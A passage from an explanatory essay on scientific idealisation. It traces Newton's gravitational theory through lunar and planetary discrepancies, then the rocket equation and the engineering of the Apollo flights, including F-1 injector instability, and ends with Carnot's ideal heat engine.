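and s has cancelled. The nearest part of the shell is at distance r − a and the furthest at r + a, so the contributions add up over a range of 2a to −Gm/r. This is the potential of a single point of mass m at the centre. A solid sphere is a nest of such shells, so the density may change with depth as long as it is the same in every direction.

This proof shows that treating a spherical planet as a point introduces no error, even at its surface. Newton could not have taken this for granted, because among the force laws he examined, only the inverse-square law and the law in which force grows in proportion to distance have this property. He says he doubted whether gravity near a planet was exactly inverse-square until he had the theorem.

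The theorem also says when the simplification fails. The Earth spins and bulges at the equator, so it is not a perfect sphere. Newton calculated what gravity would be at each latitude on a spinning Earth of uniform density. By his table, a pendulum that beats seconds should be 0.44 per cent longer at the pole than at the equator. Any difference from the table would mean that the Earth's density was not uniform, and in the first edition he suggested trying a density that increased towards the centre. By the third edition he had decided that the data supported uniform density, which is wrong. (Gravity actually varies by about 0.53 per cent.)

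In Book 2, Newton adds a resisting medium, mainly to refute René Descartes's theory that a swirling fluid carries the planets around. He was much less successful here. He assumed that resistance is a sum of separate terms, each proportional to some power of the speed, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the result "merely a curve-fit". His best evidence against the fluid was that comets cross the solar system in all directions, some against the motion of the planets, without noticeably slowing down.

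### Why the ideal orbit was useful although no planet follows it

When Newton began the *Principia*, he knew of seven ways to calculate where a planet would be. All used ellipses, but they differed in how to place the planet on its ellipse at a given time and how to find its distance from the Sun. They were similarly accurate, with errors of up to about five minutes of arc, a sixth of the full Moon's width. Astronomers could not tell from observations which was best, and if the true orbits were as complicated as Newton believed, no simple rule could fit them exactly.

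The philosopher George Smith argues in *Closing the Loop* that Newton had an answer to this difficulty. Under the law of gravity, Kepler's rule of equal areas would hold exactly for a single planet attracted by a Sun at rest. The rival methods had no theory specifying when they would be exact. Smith calls an approximation a "Newtonian idealization" if, according to a theory, it would be exact in specifiable circumstances. If the theory is right, any systematic departure from the ideal orbit must come from something real that the calculation left out, whereas a departure from a curve that merely fits the data may mean only that somebody chose the wrong curve.

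On Smith's account, astronomers calculated an orbit from the forces they knew about, subtracted it from the observed motion and looked for a pattern in what was left. When they found one, they looked for a physical cause, added it to the next calculation and repeated the process with smaller discrepancies. The cause had to be "robust", meaning that it had other effects they could check, because otherwise they could have explained away any discrepancy by inventing an invisible planet.

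A mismatch between calculation and observation therefore refutes the theory only if astronomers persistently fail to find a physical cause for it. Smith finds that in the three centuries after the *Principia*, only the roughly thirty years after 1788 had no widely recognised discrepancy. If a discrepancy alone had been enough to refute the law of gravity, astronomers would have had to give up the law almost at once.

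Smith is partly reconstructing the astronomers' method, since he admits that few of them stated it before the discovery of Neptune. He also admits that in the decades after Newton's death, the leading mathematicians treated gravity as an ordinary hypothesis to be tested by its predictions. He recognises that geodesy, the study of the Earth's shape and gravity, is a harder case for his account than orbits are. Departures from Newton's table showed that the Earth's density was uneven, but not how it varied with depth. In 1948 Georg Kreisel proved that surface measurements of gravity and shape could never determine this. Scientists worked it out from earthquake waves instead.

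### The missing half of the Moon's motion

The Moon's orbit is an oval whose long axis slowly turns, so that the apogee, the point furthest from the Earth, advances by about 3 degrees each month. Newton had proved that an orbit under a pure inverse-square force does not turn. For a nearly circular orbit, he showed that if the body travels through an angle θ from its furthest point to its nearest, the force varies as distance to the power (180/θ)² − 3. For θ = 180 degrees the power is −2. For the Moon, θ is about 181.5 degrees and the power is about −2.016, and Newton attributed the extra 0.016 to the Sun.

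But when Newton calculated the Sun's effect on the apogee, he got only half the observed motion. In his argument for the inverse-square law, he used a value for the Sun's effect twice as large as the one he gives later in the same book, without explaining why. He seems to have wondered whether the Earth's magnetism caused the rest of the motion, but he did not calculate the strength of the magnetic force from the missing motion. Smith takes this as a sign that Newton wanted independent evidence for any new force.

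In the late 1740s the French mathematician Alexis-Claude Clairaut also found half the motion, and proposed adding a term in 1/r⁴ to the law of gravity. In 1749 he discovered that the law was fine and that the calculation had stopped too early. The reason is easy to see in a later form of the theory. Let m be the ratio of the month to the year, about 0.075. For a nearly circular orbit in the same plane as the Earth's, the fraction of a turn that the apogee advances each month is

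(3/4)m² + (225/32)m³ + (4071/128)m⁴ + …

Although m is small, the later terms matter because their coefficients grow quickly. The first term gives only 1.5 degrees a month, which explains the missing factor of two. The next term adds 1.1 degrees, the one after that adds 0.4, and one more brings the total to 3.0.

So the discrepancy that had looked like a sign of a new force came from the mathematics. The idealised system of Sun, Earth and Moon included everything it needed, but nobody could solve its equations exactly, and the approximation was much less accurate than it seemed. In a 1752 essay, Euler concluded that if calculations from Newton's law disagreed with observation, one should doubt the calculations first.

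The work on the Moon also had practical results. Since Ptolemy, astronomers working from observation alone had described the Moon's motion less accurately than the planets'. In the 1750s Tobias Mayer produced lunar tables good enough for navigation. He used the kinds of correction that the theory of gravity predicted, although he fitted many of their sizes to observations. This is good evidence for putting theory first, because astronomers knew from the ideal case which corrections to look for.

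Euler's advice also held for Jupiter and Saturn, whose speeds seemed to be drifting in a way his own first calculations could not explain. In 1785 Pierre-Simon Laplace traced the drift to the planets' mutual attraction. Jupiter overtakes Saturn about every twenty years, after Saturn has gone a little more than two-thirds of the way round the Sun. Two out of three of these meetings therefore happen on the same side of the line joining the centres of the two orbits, where the planets' pulls do not quite cancel. After some 450 years, most of the meetings happen on the other side and the effect reverses. Over the full cycle of nearly 900 years, according to Smith, Saturn strays from its expected place by up to twice the apparent width of the Moon. Smith considers this a more typical success than the discovery of Neptune, because Laplace found an unnoticed effect of the known shapes of two orbits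 rather than a new object.

### One new planet, and one that did not exist

William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, and by the mid-1840s it was two minutes of arc from its calculated position. Jupiter and Saturn shift Uranus by more than that, so astronomers could see the discrepancy clearly only after subtracting their effects. One suggestion was that the inverse-square law weakened beyond Saturn. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England instead assumed an eighth planet and worked out where it should be. Observers found the planet, Neptune, close to the predicted position in 1846.

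The prediction was partly lucky. Le Verrier and Adams both gave Neptune a much more elongated orbit and a much larger mass than it has. They got its direction right mainly because the observations of Uranus happened to cover the years around 1821, when Uranus passed Neptune. Other evidence confirmed the explanation, since Neptune appeared as a disc in a telescope and disturbed Saturn as well as Uranus.

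Le Verrier next found a discrepancy in the orbit of Mercury. The perihelion, the point where Mercury is closest to the Sun, was advancing faster than it should. In 1859 he put the excess at 38 seconds of arc a century (a second is a sixtieth of a minute), and in 1882 the American astronomer Simon Newcomb revised it to 43. Newcomb later gave this breakdown:

| Contribution to the advance of Mercury's perihelion | Seconds of arc per century |
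|---|---|
| Total seen from Earth | 5,598 |
| Slow wobble of the Earth's axis | 5,023 |
| Pull of the other planets | 532 |
| Unexplained | 43 |

The obvious explanation was another undiscovered planet, as Neptune had been. Astronomers looked for a small one, Vulcan, inside Mercury's orbit, but it was not there. Newcomb rejected the other candidates too. Many would have disturbed the orbits of Venus, Earth or Mars too much. A bulge in the Sun would have worked, but measurements showed that the Sun was too round.

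For his tables of the planets, Newcomb used a correction equivalent to changing the exponent in the law of gravity from 2 to 2.00000016. The correction followed from Newton's formula relating an orbit's rotation to the force. But the new exponent would also have applied to the Moon, and in 1903 Ernest Brown showed that it was ruled out by the motion of the Moon's apogee, which had once seemed to be evidence against Newton's law.

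Albert Einstein explained Mercury's motion in 1915 with his general theory of relativity. In that theory, an orbit with average distance a and eccentricity e (a measure of how elongated it is) turns on each revolution by

6πGM / c²a(1 − e²)

radians, where M is the mass of the Sun and c is the speed of light. For Mercury this is about 0.10 seconds of arc per orbit, and Mercury completes 415 orbits a century, which gives 43. An earlier version of Einstein's theory had given only 18.

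Nobody could have known in advance that explaining Uranus's orbit would take a new planet, while explaining Mercury's would take a new theory. Both problems looked like small departures from a Newtonian orbit, and astronomers approached them the same way. Smith quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg's remark that nothing about a disagreement between theory and experiment shows that it is important. Fifty-six years passed between Le Verrier's announcement and Einstein's explanation, and the method gave astronomers no way to know when to stop looking for Vulcan.

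Mercury's orbit nevertheless strongly supports the ideal case. The 43 seconds appeared only after Newcomb had used Newton's theory to account for the other 532. Einstein needed that calculation to be right, and it was, because his theory reduces to Newton's when gravity is weak and bodies move slowly compared with light. Neptune also still explains the motion of Uranus. Smith concludes that the most lasting result of two centuries of research was the knowledge of which details of the solar system make a difference, and how much. Bohr's electron orbits, by contrast, did not survive the theory that replaced them.

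### What the method needed from astronomers

Astronomers needed a long and accurate record to notice the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, which shifted the planet's observed position by only about 9 seconds of arc a century. At that rate, the discrepancy would have taken more than 3,000 years to match the errors in the planetary tables of 1680. By the end of the nineteenth century, astronomers could predict the positions of planets to within two or three seconds of arc. Newcomb's study of the four inner planets used 62,000 observations from thirteen observatories, going back to 1750, as well as records, starting in 1631, of Mercury and Venus crossing the Sun.

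Errors in measuring time could also make a body appear to depart from its calculated orbit. In 1919 Brown published a theory of the Moon with more than 1,400 terms derived from gravity, but he still had to add one with no known cause to match the observations. In 1939 Harold Spencer Jones showed that Mercury, Venus and the Sun wandered from their calculated positions in the same pattern as the Moon, with the faster-moving bodies wandering further. This pattern came from the Earth's uneven rotation, which astronomers had been using to measure time, rather than from a force on the Moon. Spencer Jones could find it only because others had removed hundreds of gravitational effects from each orbit.

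Poor observations could mislead researchers. Newcomb found a discrepancy in the orbit of Venus that was three times its probable error, and the physicist Harold Jeffreys questioned general relativity because the theory did not explain it. The discrepancy vanished when R. L. Duncombe recalculated the orbit in the 1950s. Small irregularities in the motion of Uranus led to a long search for another planet beyond Neptune, until Myles Standish showed in 1993 that they disappeared when he used a better value for Neptune's mass, obtained from a spacecraft flyby.

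The solar system was also unusually close to Newton's ideal. The planets move through almost empty space, and the Sun has about a thousand times the mass of Jupiter, the largest planet, so a single planet orbiting a fixed Sun is a good first approximation. Astronomers could then look for small corrections one at a time, whereas a gunner who began with the parabola had left out air resistance, a force many times the weight of the ball. Astronomers could also check the theory against planets they could already see. Nobody could compare Newton's stone thrown from a mountain with a real object until the first artificial satellite went into orbit in 1957.

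## The rocket equation and the flight to the Moon

The rocket equation gives the change in speed that a rocket can produce, given the speed of its exhaust and the share of its mass that it burns. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, published it in 1903, more than twenty years before anyone flew a liquid-fuelled rocket. The paper is in his posthumous collection *Works on Rocket Technology* (1947). In it, he first rules out a gun like Newton's. A cannon 300 m long that threw a shell only 300 km high would subject everything inside the shell to a force a thousand times its normal weight, whereas a rocket can spread the push over several minutes.

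Suppose a rocket of mass m is in empty space, far from any gravity, and throws gas backwards at speed u relative to itself. In a short moment its mass changes by dm (a negative number) and its speed rises by dv. The rocket gains as much forward momentum as it gives the gas backwards:

m dv = −u dm

Dividing by m and adding up the changes from the starting mass m₀ to the final mass m₁ gives

Δv = u ln(m₀/m₁)

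Here Δv (delta-v) is the total change of speed, and ln is the natural logarithm. The ratio m₀/m₁, called the mass ratio, is therefore e^(Δv/u), where e is about 2.718. To reach the speed of its own exhaust, a rocket must start with 2.7 times its final mass. To reach twice that speed it needs 7.4 times its final mass, and to reach three times that speed it needs 20 times.

Tsiolkovsky assumed no gravity, no air, a constant exhaust speed, and gas that all left straight backwards. Each assumption is false for a rocket leaving the Earth. The equation also leaves out many things, such as the weight of the tanks and whether the engine melts. It leaves out time too, because in empty space a rocket reaches the same speed whether it burns its fuel in a minute or a year.

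He also idealised the exhaust speed, assuming that all the heat released when hydrogen burns in oxygen became motion of the gas, which gave 5.7 km/s. From this he calculated that a rocket carrying three times its own weight in fuel would almost reach orbital speed. The best hydrogen engines built since reach an exhaust speed of about 4.4 km/s. With those engines, and with allowance for gravity and air resistance, a rocket needs about seven and a half times its own weight in fuel to reach orbit.

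### Putting back gravity and air

Gravity was easy to put back. In a vertical climb it takes g off the speed every second, so for a burn that lasts a time t,

Δv = u ln(m₀/m₁) − gt

Once gravity is included, the rocket's final speed also depends on how long the engine burns. Tsiolkovsky considered a rocket carrying six times its own weight in fuel, which would reach 11.1 km/s in empty space. If the engine pushes hard enough to give ten times the acceleration of gravity, the burn lasts under two minutes and gravity takes away only a tenth of the speed. If it pushes only as hard as gravity pulls, the rocket hangs motionless for 19 minutes until its fuel runs out, then "drops like a stone".

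Burning the fuel quickly reduces the loss to gravity, but it also puts more force on the passengers and drives the rocket through the thick lower air at high speed. The American physicist Robert Goddard looked for the best compromise. In *A Method of Reaching Extreme Altitudes* (Goddard, 1919), he explained that an exact answer meant solving a new problem in the calculus of variations, the branch of mathematics that finds the best curve. Instead, he divided the climb into intervals, treated gravity, air resistance and acceleration as constant within each, and looked for the acceleration that needed the least fuel.

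Air resistance, which had mattered so much for musket balls, turned out to be a small correction for large rockets. They have little surface area for their weight and move slowly while the air is thick, so a large launcher loses only about 0.1 km/s or less to drag. Most of the loss comes from gravity. A low orbit requires about 7.8 km/s, and engineers usually allow about 9.4 km/s of delta-v to reach one.

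### Why the equation pointed to liquid fuel and stages

Exhaust speed depends heavily on the choice of propellant. The best powder charge Goddard tested gave 2.4 km/s. The F-1, the kerosene engine that lifted Apollo off the ground, gave about 3.0 km/s high in the atmosphere. The best hydrogen engines give 4.4 km/s.

For a delta-v of 9.4 km/s, the mass ratios are about 50, 23 and 8.5. At an exhaust velocity of 3.0 km/s, the tanks, engines, instruments and cargo together can make up only 4.4 per cent of the loaded rocket's mass, about the share of metal in a full can of drink. At 2.4 km/s, they can make up only 2 per cent.

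A rocket can get round this by dropping its empty tanks on the way up. Suppose each stage has an exhaust speed of 3.0 km/s, and its tanks and engines weigh 8 per cent of the stage when full. A single stage carrying no cargo at all has a mass ratio of 12.5, so its delta-v is 3.0 × ln 12.5, or 7.6 km/s. It can't reach orbit. With two stages, each has to supply 4.7 km/s, which takes a mass ratio of 4.79:

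1. To put 1 tonne in orbit, the upper stage needs a full mass of 6.15 tonnes, of which 0.49 is structure. The mass ratio is (1 + 6.15)/(1 + 0.49), or about 4.8.
2. The lower stage has to lift those 7.15 tonnes, so it must be 7.15 times as large as a stage that lifts 1 tonne. Its full mass is 43.9 tonnes.
3. The whole rocket weighs about 51 tonnes at launch.

The table repeats the calculation for other exhaust speeds and numbers of stages. The last three columns give the launch mass in tonnes for each tonne in orbit.

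| Exhaust speed | Mass ratio for 9.4 km/s | One stage | Two stages | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 km/s | 50 | impossible | 227 | 112 |
| 3.0 km/s | 23 | impossible | 51 | 39 |
| 4.4 km/s | 8.5 | 24 | 12 | 11 |

The single hydrogen stage is marginal. If its structure weighs 12 per cent instead of 8, it can't reach orbit even without cargo.

The equation favours liquid fuels but doesn't rule out solid ones. From 1961, four-stage American Scout rockets put satellites into orbit on solid fuel alone. The equation also doesn't settle the choice between liquids, because it includes the fuel's mass but not its volume. Liquid hydrogen takes up more than ten times as much room as the same mass of kerosene, so the Saturn V, the three-stage rocket that carried Apollo, burned kerosene in its huge first stage and hydrogen in the two above.

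Writers on fireworks had described rockets stacked in stages by the seventeenth century, long before the rocket equation. Calculations with the equation showed that a rocket could hardly reach orbit without stages, and how large each stage should be.

### Who had the theory, and who built the rockets

According to NASA, people had used rockets as weapons since the twelfth century, long before Tsiolkovsky analysed how they moved. The British mathematician William Moore had already published a version of the rocket equation for war rockets in the 1810s. Tsiolkovsky's contribution was to connect it with high-energy liquid fuels and spaceflight. He never built a rocket, and he wrote that the problem would need at least a thousand times more work than he had done.

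Tsiolkovsky's influence is disputed. The Soviet introduction to the 1947 collection calls it substantial at home and abroad, and quotes a 1929 letter in which the German-speaking pioneer Hermann Oberth told him he had "turned on the light". But Oberth had published his own theory in 1923, so the letter doesn't show that he learned it from Tsiolkovsky. A note on a later edition, *Collected Works of K. E. Tsiokovskiy, Volume II*, says that the 1903 paper was translated only much later and had minimal effect on research elsewhere. Soviet rocket builders knew his work. Tsiolkovsky's *Selected Works* (2006) opens with an essay on the practical significance of his proposals by Sergei Korolev, who led the design of the rocket that launched the first satellite.

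Goddard derived the theory and built rockets. An introductory note to his later article *Liquid-Propellant Rocket Development* dates his theoretical work to 1912, his patents to 1914 and his experiments to 1915. His early calculations assumed that a rocket could turn half the heat of its powder into exhaust motion. To check this, he fired ordinary rockets against a ballistic pendulum, the instrument Robins had used for bullets, and found an efficiency of about 2 per cent and an exhaust speed of only 0.3 km/s.

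He then burned smokeless powder in a strong steel chamber with a smooth, tapering nozzle that let the gas expand and speed up as it left. The efficiency rose as high as 64 per cent and the exhaust speed to 2.4 km/s. To test whether the thrust came only from the gas pushing against the air, he hung the chamber inside a steel pipe, pumped out the air and measured the recoil. The exhaust speeds were much the same as in air. An anonymous *New York Times* editorial still claimed in 1920 that rockets would be useless in empty space, according to Wooster Physicists' *A Method of Reaching Extreme Altitudes*, a college blog post about Goddard's paper.

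The measured speeds greatly reduced the starting mass he calculated. With an effective exhaust speed of 7,000 feet per second (2.1 km/s), a rocket starting at 12.3 lb could carry one pound to a height of 437 miles. With bundles of existing ship's signal rockets, sending one pound up 232 miles would take a starting mass more than six times that of the Earth. Escaping the Earth at the 7,000 feet per second exhaust speed would take 602 lb for each pound sent. By the rocket equation, that corresponds to a delta-v of 13.7 km/s, which is the escape speed of 11.2 km/s plus losses.

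But these figures described a rocket that shed its casing continuously as the powder burned, so it never carried an empty container. Goddard planned to come close to this with a mechanism that loaded one cartridge after another, like a machine gun, and with a small rocket on top of a larger one. He called both ideas "self-evidently operative" and did not test them before writing. He then spent years on the reloading mechanism but could not get it to work well enough, and in 1921 he turned to liquid fuel. His first liquid-fuelled rocket flew on 16 March 1926. It burned petrol and liquid oxygen, stayed up for 2.5 seconds and rose 12.5 m. By 1941 his team had launched 34 rockets, none of which rose higher than about 2.6 km.

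The German builders learned the theory mainly from Oberth. His 1923 book *The Rocket into Planetary Space* recommended burning alcohol or hydrogen with liquid oxygen, and inspired amateur societies that built small rockets. Wernher von Braun read the book as a schoolboy, helped Oberth with an engine test in 1930 and joined the German army's rocket programme two years later. The programme produced the V-2, which first flew successfully in October 1942. Concentration-camp prisoners built most of the V-2s, and Germany later fired thousands of them at cities.

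A V-2 weighed nearly 13 tonnes at launch and about 4 when its fuel ran out. With an exhaust speed of about 2 km/s, the rocket equation gives a delta-v of roughly 2.4 km/s, but the real missile reached about 1.6. Gravity during the 65-second burn accounts for more than half of the difference. Von Braun's team understood such calculations well, but they still burned a mixture of three-quarters alcohol and one-quarter water. The water lowered the exhaust speed, and therefore the ideal delta-v, but it also lowered the temperature so that the engine would survive. They used a single stage because that was enough for the range the army wanted.

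The builders of the large rockets therefore had the theory before they started, and used it to decide how big a rocket to build. But Goddard, Oberth and the Frenchman Robert Esnault-Pelterie had all reached the equation without Tsiolkovsky's help. The hard part of the theory was Newton's mechanics, which was already more than two centuries old.

### The route to the Moon

Two years after Oberth's book, Walter Hohmann, a German civil engineer, worked out how to travel between planets with little fuel. In *The Attainability of the Heavenly Bodies* (1925) he treated the planets' orbits as circles in one plane. His spacecraft speeds up to enter an ellipse that just touches the inner circle on one side of the Sun and the outer circle on the other. It coasts halfway around the ellipse, then speeds up again to stay in the outer orbit.

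For an orbit around a body of mass M, the speed at distance r is

v = √(GM(2/r − 1/a))

where a is half the long axis of the ellipse. On a circle, a equals r. The Earth moves round the Sun at 29.8 km/s, and a spacecraft needs 32.7 km/s at the same distance to coast out to the orbit of Mars. It arrives at 21.5 km/s, while Mars is moving at 24.1. The two changes of speed are therefore 2.9 and 2.7 km/s, before counting the gravity of the planets, and the trip takes about 259 days. This is the cheapest route with two burns between such circles. If the outer orbit is more than about twelve times as large as the inner one, a route with three burns can be cheaper.

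The same formula gives a good first estimate for the Moon. From a circular orbit 185 km above the Earth, where the speed is 7.8 km/s, a spacecraft needs to speed up by 3.1 km/s to reach the Moon's distance, and the trip would take five days. Escaping the Earth entirely would take only 0.09 km/s more, so a little extra speed shortens the trip a lot, and Apollo crews took about three days.

Hohmann's ellipse ignores the Moon's gravity. To include it, mission planners joined two orbits at an imaginary sphere about 66,000 km in radius around the Moon. Outside the sphere they counted only the Earth's gravity, and inside it only the Moon's. They matched the spacecraft's position and velocity at the boundary. Each orbit is an exact solution of Newton's two-body problem, so a planner could compare many launch dates quickly.

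Joined arcs are not accurate enough to fly. The outer arc ignores the Moon's pull, which is more than a quarter of the Earth's at the point on the boundary nearest the Earth. Planners therefore calculated the final paths by numerical integration, the method Euler had applied to cannonballs. A computer added up the pulls of the Earth, Moon and Sun, including the effect of the Earth's bulge, calculated where the spacecraft would be a short time later, and repeated the process. The planners used the joined arcs as a starting guess, then adjusted the departure and tried again if the path missed the target.

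Even a perfectly calculated trajectory would have needed correcting in flight, because no engine shuts down at exactly the right speed. An error of 1 m/s when leaving the Earth moves the far end of the simple ellipse by about 4,200 km, more than the diameter of the Moon. Apollo spacecraft had to pass only about 110 km above the Moon's surface. Ground stations tracked each spacecraft by radio, and controllers calculated the small corrections it needed.

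Apollo 11's flight plan included four chances to correct its course on the way to the Moon, at 9 and 24 hours after leaving Earth orbit and at 22 and 5 hours before entering lunar orbit. If everything went perfectly, none would be needed. The crew used only the second, a three-second burn that changed their speed by 6.4 m/s. They also used one of the three chances on the way home, for a change of 1.5 m/s. Together the two burns came to less than 0.3 per cent of the speed they gained when leaving Earth orbit.

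The Moon's gravity was less predictable, because dense regions under the surface make it uneven. Paul Muller and William Sjogren discovered this in 1968 from the tracking of earlier spacecraft. The uneven gravity was part of the reason Apollo 11 landed several kilometres beyond its target. For Apollo 12, controllers measured the error by radio during the approach and gave the crew a number that shifted the target in the lander's computer. The lander came down about 160 m from an old robotic probe that the crew wanted to visit. Controllers were able to make this correction without a complete model of the Moon's gravity.

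The rocket equation also influenced where the crew would leave their fuel. Descending from lunar orbit and climbing back takes about 4 km/s. With the lander's exhaust speed of about 3 km/s, every tonne that made the round trip needed about 2.7 tonnes of propellant, not counting tanks. In 1962 NASA chose to send down only a small lander, leaving the heat shield and the fuel for the journey home in lunar orbit.

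### What the builders had to find out by testing

The rocket equation represents a propellant only by its exhaust speed, so chemists and engineers had to find out which propellants would burn steadily without exploding. In 1931 Esnault-Pelterie lost parts of several fingers while experimenting with tetranitromethane, which supplies plenty of oxygen but can detonate. Others tried liquids that contained fuel and oxygen in the same molecule. The most energetic of these tended to blow up unpredictably, and builders mostly abandoned them.

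Tsiolkovsky had also suggested answers to some of the other practical problems, including cooling the nozzle with the cold propellants and steering with gyroscopes and a plate in the exhaust. The V-2 used versions of all three, but suggesting them had been easier than making them work. The V-2's first two launches, in June and August 1942, failed. In 1944 many V-2s still broke up as they fell back into the atmosphere. After months of test firings, engineers reduced the problem by strengthening the missile's shell.

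Simple theory was more useful for heat shields. In the early 1950s Julian Allen and Alfred Eggers, two American aerodynamicists, showed that a blunt body heats up less than a pointed one on re-entry because it leaves more of the heat in the air. Their analysis determined the general shape of the Apollo capsule, but not the material for its heat shield. A capsule returning from the Moon at 11 km/s has several times the energy needed to boil away its own weight of iron. Engineers tested a resin that chars and carries heat away, first in jets of very hot gas and then, in 1967, on an uncrewed capsule that re-entered at nearly lunar-return speed.

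The F-1 engine is the clearest example of how much work remained after the theory was complete. NASA signed the contract for it on 9 January 1959, before the propellants for Saturn's upper stages were chosen late that year. The engine burned 2.6 tonnes of kerosene and liquid oxygen a second. At sea level the exhaust left at 2.6 km/s, giving a thrust of 6.8 million newtons. The gas in the combustion chamber reached about 3,300 °C, far above the melting point of the metal walls, so 70 per cent of the fuel first passed through tubes that cooled them.

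The propellants entered through the injector, a metal plate about a metre across with rings of small holes. Jets from neighbouring holes collided and broke up into spray. If the spray burned a little faster on one side, the pressure there rose and a wave began to travel round the chamber. The wave disturbed the spray, which then burned unevenly and strengthened the wave. This feedback is called combustion instability. NASA quotes Sonny Morea, who managed the F-1 programme, as saying it could burn through the chamber in milliseconds.

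*Comprehensive Review of Liquid-Propellant Combustion Instabilities in F-1 Engines* (Oefelein and Yang, 1993) describes how engineers cured the instability. In 20 of 44 full-scale injector tests between January 1959 and May 1960, combustion became unstable spontaneously, with pressure swings larger than the average chamber pressure. More failures followed, and in October 1962 NASA and the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, started Project First to solve the problem.

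The programme began with the three most promising injectors. All three became unstable and stayed so until the propellant stopped flowing. Two had baffles, metal walls 7.6 cm high that divided the injector face into 13 compartments. The third was almost identical to one of these but had no baffles. Adding baffles to this design more than halved the pressure swings, but the engine became unstable by itself more often.

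Engineers set off a small bomb inside a running engine instead of waiting for it to become unstable on its own. The explosion briefly doubled the pressure, and they measured how long the engine took to settle. The maximum allowed time eventually became 45 milliseconds.

The cure was a combination of changes:

- Research at Princeton had suggested that burning close to the injector encouraged the waves. Engineers widened the fuel holes, so that the fuel came out more slowly in larger drops and burned further away. On the version of that pair with baffles, disturbances that had never died out now did so in about 0.4 seconds, and after another widening in 0.2. On one without baffles, wider holes brought no stability at all.
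- Tilting the oxygen jets away from the baffles cut the settling time from about 60 thousandths of a second to less than 13. Oefelein and Yang call this the most important single reason for the stability of the improved injector.
- Engineers reduced the fuel they sprayed along the chamber wall for cooling from 10.9 per cent of the total to 4.6 and later 3.2. Pockets of unburned fuel had been setting off the waves again after they died down.

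The engine qualified for crewed flight in September 1966. By then engineers had run about 3,200 full-scale tests, some 2,000 of them in Project First. They had tried 14 patterns of holes and 15 arrangements of baffles, which *U.S. Manned Rocket Propulsion Evolution* counts as 210 injector designs. From 1967 to 1973, 65 F-1 engines launched 13 Saturn V rockets without instability.

NASA's account gives most of the credit to the baffles. They were necessary, since no injector without them ever recovered from a bomb, but some early injectors with baffles also failed. Engineers used small experiments and partial theories to decide what to try, and more than 90 per cent of the Project First tests used variants of one promising design. But they could not use those theories to predict whether a particular injector would be stable at full size. A faint 500-hertz "buzz" persisted through much of the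 programme, and engineers never fully explained it. In 1993 Oefelein and Yang still regarded the records of full-scale tests as the most reliable information available to designers.

Other builders avoided the problem instead of solving it. The V-2's designers could not scale up the injector of a smaller engine, so they fitted 18 small burner cups to the head of one chamber. Soviet engineers gave each engine on Korolev's rocket four small chambers instead of a single large one. These choices do not appear in the rocket equation, where the only property of the engine is the speed of its exhaust.

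The planners of the Moon flight learned from the theory that chemical fuel would be enough, that they needed several stages, that hydrogen was worth its difficulties in the upper stages, and roughly which route to take. They could also have used it to show that some plans were hopeless, as Goddard did for bundled signal rockets, and no amount of testing would have changed that. But a few people reached most of these conclusions in a few years. A theorist who kept working on the equation until 1962 could not have helped the F-1's engineers decide where to drill the injector holes.

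## Carnot's perfect heat engine, worked out a century after the real ones

Unlike the builders of large rockets, the builders of steam engines worked without a theory for more than a century. In 1712 Thomas Newcomen built an engine to pump water out of a mine. It filled a cylinder with steam and then sprayed in cold water, so that the steam condensed and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down. The spray also chilled the cylinder, so the engine wasted much of its next charge of steam reheating it. James Watt noticed this loss in the 1760s, and in 1769 he patented a design that condensed the steam in a separate vessel so that the cylinder stayed hot.

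The first Newcomen engines turned roughly half a per cent of the heat from their coal into useful work. In the 1770s John Smeaton roughly doubled that through methodical trials on a model engine, and Watt's early engines reached two or three per cent. By the 1820s the best engines in the Cornish mines could raise 65 million pounds of water by one foot on a bushel (88 lb) of coal, an efficiency of about 6.5 per cent.

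Sadi Carnot, a young French engineer, published *Reflections on the Motive Power of Fire* in 1824. The 1890 English edition, *Reflections on the Motive Power of Heat*, includes an 1849 commentary by William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin. Carnot credited English engineers with creating the steam engine, but he thought attempts to improve it were still "directed almost by chance". He wanted to know whether there was a limit to the work an engine could get from a given amount of heat, and whether air or alcohol vapour might do better than steam.

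### The ideal engine

Carnot imagined some air in a cylinder with a piston, together with a hot body and a cold body that always stay at the same temperature. The engine repeats four steps:

1. The cylinder touches the hot body. The air expands and pushes the piston out, drawing in enough heat to stay at the hot temperature.
2. The cylinder touches nothing. The air goes on expanding, and cools until it is as cold as the cold body.
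3. The cylinder touches the cold body. The piston compresses the air, which gives up heat and stays at the cold temperature.
4. The cylinder touches nothing. The piston compresses the air further, which warms it to the hot temperature again.

Hot air pushes harder than cold air in the same space, so the engine gains more work from the expansion than it uses for the compression.

Carnot's piston has no friction and his cylinder leaks no heat. He also assumed that the air stays exactly as hot as the hot body while drawing heat from it. Heat flows only from hotter things to colder ones, so he admitted that the temperatures must differ, but said we can suppose the difference "as slight as we please". The smaller the difference, the more slowly heat flows, so an engine that met the ideal exactly would take forever to complete each stroke and would deliver no power.

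Carnot assumed this because an engine loses a chance to do work when heat passes straight from a hot thing to a colder one without making anything expand. In his cycle this never happens, because the air changes temperature only by changing its volume. Watt's condenser had removed a loss of this kind, from hot steam meeting cold metal, more than fifty years before Carnot stated the rule.

With modern gas theory the efficiency takes a few lines. Let the volumes at the start of the four steps be V₁, V₂, V₃ and V₄, and let T_h and T_c be the hot and cold temperatures, measured from absolute zero. The air takes in heat Q_h = nRT_h ln(V₂/V₁) in the first step and gives up Q_c = nRT_c ln(V₃/V₄) in the third. In the second and fourth steps the temperature depends only on how far the volume changes. Both steps cover the same range of temperature, so V₃/V₂ = V₄/V₁, and therefore V₂/V₁ = V₃/V₄. The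 logarithms cancel, and the share of the heat that becomes work is

(Q_h − Q_c)/Q_h = 1 − T_c/T_h

Carnot gives the boiler temperature of a high-pressure engine of his day as 160 °C and the condenser temperature as 40 °C. These are 433 and 313 degrees above absolute zero, so the limit on the engine's efficiency is 1 − 313/433, or about 28 per cent.

### Why no other engine can do better

That calculation covers only an engine filled with air. Carnot's own argument covers every possible engine. It relies on the ideal cycle being able to run backwards, using the work it would have produced to carry the same amount of heat from the cold body to the hot one.

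Suppose the ideal engine gets 28 units of work from 100 units of heat, and a rival gets 30 from the same heat between the same temperatures. If the rival drives the ideal engine backwards, that uses 28 of its 30 units of work and returns all 100 units of heat to the hot body. Two units of work are left over, and the pair can repeat this indefinitely. Carnot rejected this as perpetual motion, so the rival can't exist.

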